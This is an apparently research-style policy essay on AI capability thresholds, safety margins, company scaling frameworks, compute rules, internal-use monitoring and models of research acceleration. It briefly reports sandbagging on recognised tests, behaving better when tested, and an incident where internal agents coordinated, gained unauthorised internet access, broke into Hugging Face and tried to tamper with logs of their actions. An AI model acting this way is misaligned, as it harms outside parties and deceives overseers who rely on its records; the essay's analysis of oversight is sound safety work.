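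The measurement error is harder to allow for. If the 2 points are a standard error, a test underestimates capability by more than that about one time in six, and a margin of 3.3 points is needed to cover 19 cases in 20. Some errors are also biased in one direction, so repeating a test doesn't remove them. Anthropic (2026) discloses that some of its early evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step. Omitting them can make a model look weaker than it is. Mehta also cites evidence that models can deliberately underperform on tests they recognise.

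Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold buffer in scaling as a margin, but the company found that its methods could not predict capability well enough to set one. It dropped the buffer in October 2024. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, because rushed testing had lowered quality. In the ECI example, the longer interval raises the required margin from 5.75 to 9.5 points. Even with a perfect test, the margin would be 7.5 points, so better testing could not make up for the longer interval at that pace of growth.

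### What the companies' rules require

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in July 2026, covers four kinds of capability: help with making known chemical or biological weapons, help with making new ones, sabotage by AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. At each threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that the risk is contained, but it does not specify which tests should decide this. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own, because a careful company that paused might leave AI development to less careful ones.

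The policy still contains a hold, but it depends on how close competitors are. The hold applies if Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay development and release until it can make the safety argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If the safeguards take eight months and the lead lasts five, the commitment lapses three months before the safeguards are ready. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases.

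Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, objects that this abandons the company's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop. GovAI concludes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company would not keep, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A risk model should count a promise only to the extent that the company would keep it under pressure, so GovAI's point is a good reason not to assume the older policy guaranteed a pause.

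The automated-research threshold also shows how hard it can be to tell whether a system has crossed a threshold. One way to meet it is for AI to double the rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's unredacted figures to calculate that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. No current measure of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

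In November 2026 Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It had earlier admitted that it recognised a past acceleration only after it had happened. Acting on a forecast, like setting a margin, applies the rule before measurements reach the threshold. Outsiders cannot check this forecast because some of the evidence is confidential.

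OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels. Models at the High level need adequate safeguards before release, and models at the Critical level also need them during development. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) explains that a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help. An internal advisory group can recommend release, further tests or stronger protections, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, according to the company's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

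OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, as a precaution. About seven months later, on 1 September, it designated Astra as its first Critical model in *Path to Astra*. By then, its Preparedness Framework had gone more than 16 months without a new version. The April 2025 analysis *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had noted that the company had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities. In August 2026, OpenAI was preparing a new version and had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

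OpenAI did allow for uncertainty. On 7 August, more than three weeks before the designation, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. Acting when a developer cannot rule out that a model is Critical has much the same effect as allowing for measurement error.

Meeting the requirements for one release does not determine how many people will later have similar abilities. Within eight weeks of the Astra designation, OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Terra to all Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users. Terra is also Critical in cybersecurity and has the protections built for Astra. According to OpenAI, it matches GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark of professional tasks at a tenth of the price per token. Even if the safeguards stop the same share of harmful attempts as before, wider use means more attempts succeed.

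The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closest to the margin formula. It defines critical capability levels and sets a lower alert threshold for early-warning tests, meant to flag a model that may reach a critical level before the next round of tests. A model at a critical level needs a safety review before an external launch. For abilities that could greatly speed up AI research, the review also covers large-scale internal use.

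| Rule | Measure | Consequence above the threshold | Type of trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 version | Help with weapons, potential for sabotage, automation of research | Planned safeguards and published risk analysis; a delay only with a significant lead or to match safer competitors | Capability |
| OpenAI, April 2025 version | Abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | Capability |
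| Google DeepMind, September 2025 version | Critical capability levels, with earlier alerts | Safety review before launch, and before some internal use | Capability |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations in training | Notification, evaluation, adversarial testing and incident reports | Compute |

### Compute thresholds

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). The presumption gives the developer extra duties but does not block the model's release. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

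The computing power used to train a model is an indirect measure of its danger, and the relation between them changes. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a capability that once took 10^25 operations takes about a ninth of that two years later, so an equally dangerous model falls below the threshold. A developer can also make a small model more capable by training it on a large model's answers, or let a finished model reason for longer, which adds nothing to its training total. A specialised biology model might be dangerous with far less training than a harmless general one. As hardware gets cheaper, the threshold also covers more models that are no longer near the frontier.

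A threshold based on computing power can be applied before training starts, because the developer already knows how much the training run will use. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second will pass 10^25 operations after 29 days. A regulator can therefore require secure storage and a testing plan before the model exists. A capability test has to wait until there is a model to test, and the model might deliberately do badly on it, whereas it cannot change how much computing power went into its training.

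These objections rule out using compute alone to decide whether a release is safe. They matter less if compute only selects which models need a closer look and capability tests then determine the safeguards. Regulators would still have to cut the compute threshold by two-thirds every year to keep catching the same capability in the example, and it would soon cover many small developers.

### Danger before release

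A rule about public release does not apply to systems that a company uses only internally. Mehta notes that the EU's law imposes some duties during development, but internal tools that a company never intends to sell are largely outside formal regulation. Chan and colleagues find that existing mandatory reporting frameworks either cover internal use in AI research inadequately or do not specify what companies must report.

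In July 2026 this gap led to harm outside OpenAI. The company had set roughly 1,200 internal agents to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board and gained unauthorised access to the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get private information, and tried to tamper with the records of their own actions.

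No check at public release could have prevented this, because the harm happened during testing. Testing for a dangerous ability can itself cause damage if the isolation fails, a risk that the switch model leaves out. Stronger containment must therefore start before the tests that are meant to reveal the ability, which is another reason to set its threshold with a margin or to base it on an early indicator such as compute.

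Mehta's proposed risk score has a related weakness. It multiplies a model's effective compute by its autonomy and its reach, so a perfectly isolated model scores close to zero. A model with an effective compute of 100, full autonomy and a reach of 0.01 scores 1. If it escapes and its reach rises to 0.5, its score jumps to 50 with no change in capability. He therefore proposes setting a minimum reach value for models above a certain capability, so that isolation alone could never make them count as safe.

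Internal use is also too extensive for people to inspect directly. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, report that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. The company's monitors flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people reviewed about 50. At that rate, reviewers would need 100 weeks to work through an incident that produced 5,000 flags. The company could presumably review faster in an emergency, but Pistillo and colleagues doubt that this would be enough in a severe one.

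One solution is to use several triggers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. Since the incident, OpenAI has also aimed to train frontier models without live internet access. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater misalignment or research-automation risks than those it has already analysed, but does not require it to stop using the model. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that in November 2026 the company also announced a 14-day wait before new frontier models may help improve later ones. This wait limits the pace of development as well as internal use.

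### How long a hold can last

A hold keeps an ability from the public only until another developer offers it, perhaps in an open-weight model. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that open-weight models matched the best models' ECI scores after about three months on average. Results from the simulated 32-step network attack suggest a similar lag in 2026. AISI reported the first success by an open-weight model about three months after it reported the first by a closed model. However, the open-weight model succeeded less often, and publication dates show only roughly when an ability became available.

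If the lag is three months and a hold lasts eight, people can get a comparable system elsewhere for the last five months of the hold. But the lag behind a held system may be longer than the measured lag, because developers of open-weight models can't train on its answers as they can with a public model.

Competition can also end a hold early. OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections, as *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reports. If every developer had such a clause and used it, the least careful one could lower the standard for all of them. A model with a fixed threshold for each company would leave out this effect.

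A short hold can still be valuable if defenders use the time. Suppose a held system finds 400 flaws in widely used software, and the developer sends the list to the software's maintainers. If they repair 150 a month, they finish before an open-weight model with the same ability arrives three months later. If they repair only 50 a month, 250 flaws remain when it arrives, and attackers can use it to find them even if the developer continues to hold back the original system.

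## Estimating the parameters from data

The necessary length of a hold and size of a safety margin depend on how fast capability grows. Whether that growth will speed up depends on the strength of the feedback in AI research. Researchers can estimate some of these quantities from public data. For others they have only surveys and company figures that outsiders cannot check, and for a few they have no estimate.

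### The pace of capability growth

In Epoch AI's data up to December 2025, the best ECI score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024. The more recent figure is 14 points a year since September 2024. The pace is fairly steady, but an index of released models leaves out the systems that companies keep for internal use.

The index is also hard to translate into other quantities. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from Epoch AI's data that the score rises by about 15 points with ten times as much computing power for training, and by 4.5 points with twice as much. By that estimate, capability has grown about as fast as it would have if developers had increased computing power tenfold every year without improving their algorithms. But this comparison doesn't measure how much more harm a model can do, which is the quantity a risk model requires.

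Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether four measures of AI capability had changed pace. It fitted several straight and accelerating curves to each measure and checked how well they predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. A new kind of model can raise the pace even if AI had no part in inventing it, so acceleration alone is not evidence of feedback.

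METR's time horizon is easier to interpret because it is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the horizon was 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It doubled about every 6.3 months from GPT-4 to o1 and about every 3.4 months from o1 to Claude Opus 4.6.

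The estimated doubling time therefore depends on where the data start. METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, gives three estimates for the same series. The table also shows how long growing from a 12-hour horizon to a 167-hour one (about a month of work) would take with each doubling time.

| Start of the data | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time from 12 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
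| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 24 months |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 16 months |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 11 months |

A law that took 18 months to pass would be in time under the first row's figures but too late under those in the other two. A long data series averages over periods when developers used quite different methods, while a short one includes few models and may reflect a single burst of progress. A safety margin has to cover the fastest plausible growth, so the 89-day figure suits it better than the other extreme.

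The required success rate matters as much as the start date. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that this model's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. If the model had failed at a constant rate per minute of work, as the formula for tasks with many steps assumes, its 80 per cent horizon would have been about 93 minutes. The actual figure is much lower, which suggests that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty for AI, so that a model fails some short ones and completes some long ones. An attacker who can try repeatedly may need only a 50 per cent success rate, whereas a company that relies on AI to check its safeguards needs far more than 80 per cent. The same model could therefore be useful to the attacker long before it is reliable enough for the company.

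METR is also running out of tasks that are long enough. Understanding AI reports an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. That is a span of 3.7 doublings, or 11 months of progress if the horizon doubles every 89 days. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and it could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least that long. A growth rate can't be calculated from a lower bound, so this measure has become least informative for the most capable models.

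### Estimates of r

Researchers cannot observe r directly, but they can infer it if research effort and software efficiency have both grown steadily for some time. In that case r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If both triple every year, r is 1. If effort triples while efficiency grows ninefold, r is 2, because ln 9 is twice ln 3.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used historical data of this kind from three subfields of AI research and found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI does all the research, progress would become ten times faster within about 1.5 years if r stayed at these levels and nothing else held research back. They stress that the uncertainty about r is substantial.

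The 1.5 years also depend on how fast software is improving when the acceleration starts. If no work is duplicated, Jones's equation gives the time until progress is ten times faster as

t = 0.9 / [(1 − 1/r) g]

where g is the initial growth rate of efficiency (ln 3, or about 1.1, if efficiency triples in a year). Starting from a yearly tripling, progress becomes ten times faster after 1.7 years if r is 1.9, but only after 4.9 years if r is 1.2. Starting from tenfold growth a year, it takes 0.8 and 2.3 years. At the low end of the range, 1.5 years would require efficiency to be growing about 37-fold a year at the start.

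A fast start is conceivable. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that such companies employ today. It is harder to estimate how much they would speed up research.

### The 15 per cent threshold and the 9 per cent estimate

Cunningham and colleagues also write their condition for self-sustaining acceleration, which does not require full automation, as a product of three elasticities:

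(return to research) × (research gain per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of efficiency growth) > 1

Cunningham and colleagues use 1 for the return to research, because they take algorithmic efficiency and research effort each to be tripling every year. The last term is about 6.5, the number of points the ECI rises when efficiency grows by a factor of e, or 2.72. This value comes from the effect of training compute, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect. The middle term must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so for Anthropic to meet the condition, switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make its research about 15 per cent more productive.

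The figure of 9 per cent comes from a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that, by April 2026, Claude made them about four times as productive. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, compounded. The team thinks the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and concludes that AI progress was not sustaining its own acceleration over this period.

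This conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues list several published estimates, and the table shows how the threshold changes under each one if the other inputs stay the same. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied return to research | Gain needed per ECI point |
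|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining of small models | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining of the largest models | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | Pretraining (used in the calibration) | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 2.10 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the threshold falls to 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent gain. Replacing one published estimate with another can therefore reverse the conclusion that research is not yet self-amplifying.

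An average over 16 points can also hide a recent increase. Suppose researchers became only 10 per cent more productive over the first 8 points, because early coding assistants were of little use. For the total gain to be fourfold, each of the last 8 points must then have added more than 17 per cent, which is above the threshold. The team expects the gain per point to be rising, so the average probably understates the current value even if the survey overstates the total.

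Other evidence suggests a much lower gain. The survey concerns people's own work, but research also needs computing power for experiments. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts salaries at about a third of the cost of training models. If labour accounts for a third of research and the contributions of the inputs multiply, a fourfold gain in labour productivity multiplies total research by only 1.6, or about 3 per cent per ECI point.

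The team also describes a method that doesn't need surveys. If a company spends its money efficiently, an input's share of the research budget indicates how much it adds to research. The gain per ECI point is then γS, where S is the share of research spending that goes on running AI systems, and γ measures how far a more capable system can replace a larger number of less capable ones. In older data, γ is between 0.15 and 0.3. If γ is 0.3, running AI systems would have to take up about half of the research budget to reach the 15 per cent threshold, and if γ is 0.15, even the whole budget would not be enough.

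There are no public data on S, but S is probably rising fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The share can't exceed 100 per cent, so it must have been 1 per cent or less at the start. Such rapid growth undermines the calibration, which assumes that research effort triples each year and that progress follows a steady path.

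### What companies measure themselves

Companies publish many figures on how much AI contributes to their research, and nearly all have risen steeply. Pistillo and colleagues report that by November 2026 Claude was writing more than 90 per cent of the code Anthropic added to its codebase. Anthropic also rates tasks by how much of the work AI does. At the "AI leads" level, AI systems complete most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve. The share of Anthropic's research work at this level rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work.

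These figures are easy to extrapolate badly because different growth curves can fit the same data points. Suppose the share of work that AI leads rose from 1 to 26 per cent in six months. If it keeps growing at the same percentage rate, it will reach 90 per cent a little over two months later. If it follows an S-curve, it will take five and a half months, and if it gains the same number of percentage points each month, it will take more than 15 months.

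The figures also don't measure research progress. An agent's working day may produce a useful result or a failed attempt, and the code share can't rise much further even if AI becomes far more useful. Cunningham and colleagues note that the lines of code each Anthropic engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to calculate from this how much faster research became, though he says others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

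Writing code is only part of an engineer's job. Suppose an engineer spends half the week coding and half on work such as planning and interpreting results, and every piece of code requires a fixed amount of this other work. Even if coding took no time, output could only double. An eightfold rise in lines of code would mean that AI also sped up the other work, or that much of the new code needed little thought. The number of lines would be the same in both cases, but the first explanation implies a large gain in research and the second a small one.

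Asking staff directly leads to different problems. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, which produced estimates of a 1.4- to 2-fold gain, and distinguished between how much faster people work and how much more valuable their work becomes. An analyst who used to make five charts a week might make 20 with AI, but if the extra 15 are barely useful, the analyst works four times as fast and produces only slightly more value. Value is closer to what a growth model needs, but respondents find it harder to judge. AI can also make more valuable tasks possible, which a measure of speed misses.

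When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it recommended a larger sample, different framing and more detailed answer options for the company's staff survey. Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as negative. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

Direct tests of AI systems give mixed results. According to Cunningham and colleagues, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but they solve few complex debugging problems. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Such uneven results do not show how much the overall pace has changed, so the pace itself needs measuring.

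### METR's study of Anthropic

METR measured the pace of capability growth inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the company gave METR data on training, computing power and the results of unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR found that Anthropic's own version of the ECI grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Drawing on other evidence as well, METR judges that capabilities on well-specified tasks are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true factor could be 1.3 or 3.

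METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, with considerable uncertainty. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without AI the pace would have risen only to about 1.2. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports far higher estimates from informal staff polls, in which users of the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence, partly because a gain in individual productivity does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

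Some people read the same record as a single jump at Claude Mythos, with otherwise unchanged progress. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the results of public models alone could support this reading. If an index normally gains 15 points a year, a gain of 28 could come from a one-off jump of 13 points or from a pace almost twice as fast. The next year's gain would be 15 points after a one-off jump, but 28 at the faster pace. Including the unreleased models favours continued acceleration and raises the estimate from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published earlier to 1.9. However, a few models from one company are a small sample, and outsiders cannot test them.

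METR also warns that its index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. But automating more of the research could accelerate progress further. METR saw no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously limit progress over the next 12 months, but its view of these bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it is not confident in this finding.

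Now that the pace of progress has doubled, a safety margin set for the old pace would be too small. But the doubling is not an estimate of R_AI, because progress can be fast even when small gains do not amplify.

Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic, which had the right to redact confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says many of METR's conclusions match his own. He defends the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster.

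### Why the causes are hard to separate

Even complete records of AI research would not show whether progress came from more staff, more chips or more useful AI, because all three have grown together. Different parameter values can therefore fit the data equally well, in which case statisticians say the parameters are not identified.

Suppose a company's staff, its computing power for experiments and the efficiency of its algorithms all triple every year. A model in which all the progress comes from staff would fit this data perfectly, and so would one in which it all comes from experiments. More years of the same kind of growth would not help to choose between them. But if the company then gained AI researchers equivalent to ten times its staff, with no extra chips, the first model would predict a dramatic acceleration and the second would predict none.

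The real figures are close to this example. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the staff of leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, while the total supply of AI chips grew 3.3-fold a year. An estimate of r that counts only labour as effort attributes the extra chips' contribution to labour. Chan and colleagues conclude that the limited data rule out an explosion driven by software alone if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest models grow, but nobody knows whether they do.

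Estimates of algorithmic efficiency have a similar weakness, because researchers usually calculate it as the part of the rise in capability that computing power does not explain. If they underestimate the computing power behind a new model, they credit the difference to better algorithms. Since 2024, developers have published little about the computing power behind their models, so this error could be large for the period in which AI began to help with research. The estimates also include gains from better training data, although an AI that finds algorithms quickly may not be as good at producing data.

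A company could separate the causes by randomly giving some teams more researchers, others more computing power, and others both, then comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive and suggest using AI systems in place of the additional people. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If they expected little from either increase alone but a great deal from the two together, a shortage of chips would probably limit what automated researchers could achieve. Managers might guess wrongly, but their answers would at least concern the parameter that the historical record leaves open.

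### Parameters without estimates

Several quantities in the models have no measured value, including all the components of R_AI in Burtsev's model and the spread of gains between laboratories. The available evidence is indirect. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude sessions spend about 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input. This suggests that people limit how much of AI's potential reaches the research, but it doesn't show by how much.

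There is slightly more evidence on the delay before an improvement speeds up research. Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can take three months or more. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026. If each model helped to build the next, the delay would be much shorter than the half-year in Burtsev's scenarios. But the training runs may have overlapped, and a finished model may not contribute to research immediately.

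The risk side of the models has even fewer numbers. No one has used the capability scale to measure how fast safeguards improve, so the readiness gap has no empirical value. The capability levels at which most dangers begin are also unknown. Researchers can measure response time in individual cases. In an incident that Pistillo and colleagues describe, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person started reviewing it three minutes later, and the company stopped the run after another two and a half hours. One incident cannot show how long the response would take if thousands of alarms went off at once.

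### What companies are asked to publish

Researchers have asked AI companies for data that would fill many of these gaps. The table lists their main requests and the quantities each would help estimate.

| Quantity | Data requested | Proposed by |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Computing power used to train models since 2024 | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Growth in research effort | Spending on staff, experiments and running AI for research, over time | Cunningham and colleagues; Chan and colleagues |
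| AI's contribution to research | Share of technical advances that AI systems produce | Cunningham and colleagues; Chan and colleagues |
| Share of dangerous actions that oversight misses | Results of tests with deliberately planted flaws | Pistillo and colleagues |
| Response time | Time from an agent's action to the alarm, the human review and the repair | Pistillo and colleagues |

The spending data would be especially useful because both the estimate of r and the cost-share calculation use them, and they would reveal little about how any particular algorithm works. Planted flaws would let researchers directly estimate how often safeguards fail, which the simple formula for the rate of harm requires. American airport security already uses a similar method, adding images of weapons to screeners' X-ray displays to see how many they notice. AI companies have allowed outside tests of some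 automated monitors, but Pistillo and colleagues found no comparable published test of the people who review the alarms. They caution that both people and AI systems may perform better when they suspect a test, so the measured failure rate would probably be too low.

As an alternative to publication, Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standardised reports to officials and independent auditors, which would reduce the risk of giving competitors a guide to faster progress. Pistillo and colleagues also propose confidential disclosure and doubt that voluntary access will be enough. A check of how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety was planned for METR's study but was dropped partway through.

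## Testing a governance target in a model

Governments can't yet use a model to estimate how much risk a policy would leave, because so many quantities are unmeasured. But a model is useful for testing whether a governance target would work if the model's assumptions were true. If a target fails even in a simple model, where everyone knows the rules and can measure every quantity exactly, its supporters need to explain why it would work in practice.

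The test has five steps:

1. Choose the quantities that make up the model's state and write a rule for how each one changes.
2. Declare the safe set.
3. Write the target as a constraint on what developers may do, such as "capability in use may grow by at most 1 point a year".
4. Find the starting points from which every path that obeys the constraint stays in the safe set.
5. Disturb the model with shocks, delays and changed parameters, and repeat the fourth step.

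Declaring the safe set before running the model keeps the modeller from choosing it to fit the results. The fourth step takes the most work and uses mathematics from viability theory, which the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed for systems that have to stay within limits.

Suppose a car is heading for a cliff edge 50 metres away and needs 40 metres to stop. At least one path keeps the car on the road, so its state belongs to what Aubin called the viability kernel. If the car needs 60 metres to stop, its state is outside the kernel, even though the car is still on the road.

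The viability kernel, the set of states from which at least one path stays safe, is the right test for a government that directly controls AI development. A government that sets a rule and lets developers do anything the rule permits needs a stricter test, because developers may not take a safe path even when one exists. It has to find the states from which every permitted path stays safe, which mathematicians call the invariance kernel.

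### Working backwards from limits

Climate researchers were using a similar procedure in the 1990s. In *The Tolerable Windows Approach* (1999), Petschel-Held, Schellnhuber and colleagues first defined which climates were tolerable and then calculated which emissions paths would stay within those limits. Most studies instead started from an emissions scenario and calculated its effects. According to the IPCC's *Inverse modelling and guardrail analysis*, methods like Petschel-Held's produce a corridor of allowable emissions rather than prescribing a single path.

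The declared window limited warming to 2 °C above the pre-industrial level and its rate to 0.2 °C a decade. Within the last degree below the temperature limit, the permitted rate fell in proportion to the square root of the remaining distance, so at a quarter of a degree below the limit it was 0.1 °C a decade. The team also checked that the climate would stay inside the window after the calculation ended if emissions stopped, so that a path could not count as tolerable merely because it failed later.

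These limits rested partly on judgement. The ceiling was half a degree above the temperature of the last warm period between ice ages. The speed limit came from an expert judgement of how much economic damage a society could bear. Petschel-Held and colleagues stress that people have to negotiate such limits. The IPCC, the UN's scientific panel on climate change, added that the results depend strongly on the chosen constraints and on how sensitive the model is.

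Unexpectedly, the path that allowed the most fossil fuel use within the window began with a burst of 125 billion tonnes of carbon, about 16 years' worth of emissions at the rate of the time. This immediately raised the rate of warming to the permitted maximum, and later emissions kept it there. The path was correct under the stated constraints, because none of them required emissions to change gradually. Adding that requirement removed the burst and reduced total emissions up to 2195 by only about 7 per cent.

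Anyone testing an AI target should look for the equivalent of this burst, which is the most extreme behaviour that still complies with the target. Modellers will miss it if they try only sensible paths, and a company with a strong incentive might find it.

A safe set can also include a tolerance for risk. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) describes a study that calculated which emissions kept the chance of committing the Atlantic circulation to a shutdown below a chosen level. One high-emissions scenario left the range for a 5 per cent chance around 2035 and the range for 10 per cent around 2065. *Spaces of anthropogenic CO₂ emissions compatible with climate boundaries* (Bossy, Ciais and colleagues, 2025) defines the safety of a path as its probability of staying within one or several limits. A target for AI could similarly require, for example, that 95 of every 100 simulated paths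 stay in the safe set.

### A small model of the readiness gap

The readiness gap, g, is how far the capability in use is ahead of what safeguards can handle. The following model of it is an illustration, and none of its numbers come from data:

dg/dt = v − k g e^(−g/G)

Capability in use grows by v points a year. The second term is how fast safeguards improve. While the gap is small, this rate is roughly proportional to the gap, because a larger gap produces more incidents to learn from and more pressure to act. The factor e^(−g/G) weakens this response as the gap widens, because people can no longer understand the failures they are trying to prevent.

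If k is 1 a year and G is 4 points, safeguards improve by 0.78 points a year at a gap of 1 point, by 1.47 at a gap of 4 and by only 0.60 at a gap of 12. The rate is highest at a gap of 4, where it equals 4/e points a year. If capability grows faster than that, the gap keeps widening.

When v is 1, the gap settles at 1.43 and returns there after any disturbance that doesn't push it above 8.61. Above that level, safeguards improve by less than 1 point a year, so the gap keeps growing. The table shows the results for other speeds. Its last two columns assume that the gap starts at 1.43.

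| Growth in capability, v | Resting gap | Gap above which it runs away | Years until gap passes 6 | Years until gap passes 8.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 13.0 | Never | Never |
| 1 | 1.43 | 8.61 | Never | Never |
| 1.4 | 2.87 | 5.40 | Never | Never |
| 2 | None | Any gap | 7.5 | 10.7 |
| 3 | None | Any gap | 2.8 | 4.3 |

The model has a fold at a speed of 1.47 and hysteresis, like the equations for tipping points. Both results depend on the assumption that safeguards fail when they are too far behind, so a reader who rejects it has no reason to accept them. Without the factor e^(−g/G), which represents this assumption, the gap would settle at v/k at any speed.

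### Which starting points pass

Suppose the model's user declares any gap of up to 6 safe, and the target is a speed limit. In this model, a faster path always leads to a larger gap, so the user needs to check only the fastest path the limit allows.

A limit of 1 point a year on capability growth passes from every starting point in the safe set. Even at a gap of 6, safeguards improve by 1.34 points a year, which is faster than the limit lets capability grow, so the gap shrinks. A limit of 1.4 fails from some starting points. If the gap starts at 5.7, safeguards improve by slightly less than 1.4 points a year, so developers can obey the limit every day and still leave the safe set. The highest limit that works from the whole safe set is 1.34, which is below the 1.47 at which the resting point disappears.

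The table also shows how much time a government has to react if there is no limit. At a speed of 2, the gap leaves the safe set after 7.5 years, and the government then has 3.2 years to bring growth back to 1. At a speed of 3, it has 1.4 years. A legislature that starts when the gap leaves the safe set and needs 18 months to act would be in time at a speed of 2 but slightly too late at a speed of 3.

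Once the gap has passed 8.61, returning to capability growth of 1 point a year no longer helps. A complete stop still does, because even slow improvement in safeguards narrows the gap when no new capability is coming into use. From a gap of 10, a stop of about a year and a half would bring it back below 8.61, and growth of 1 point a year could then resume.

### Does the limit have to be permanent?

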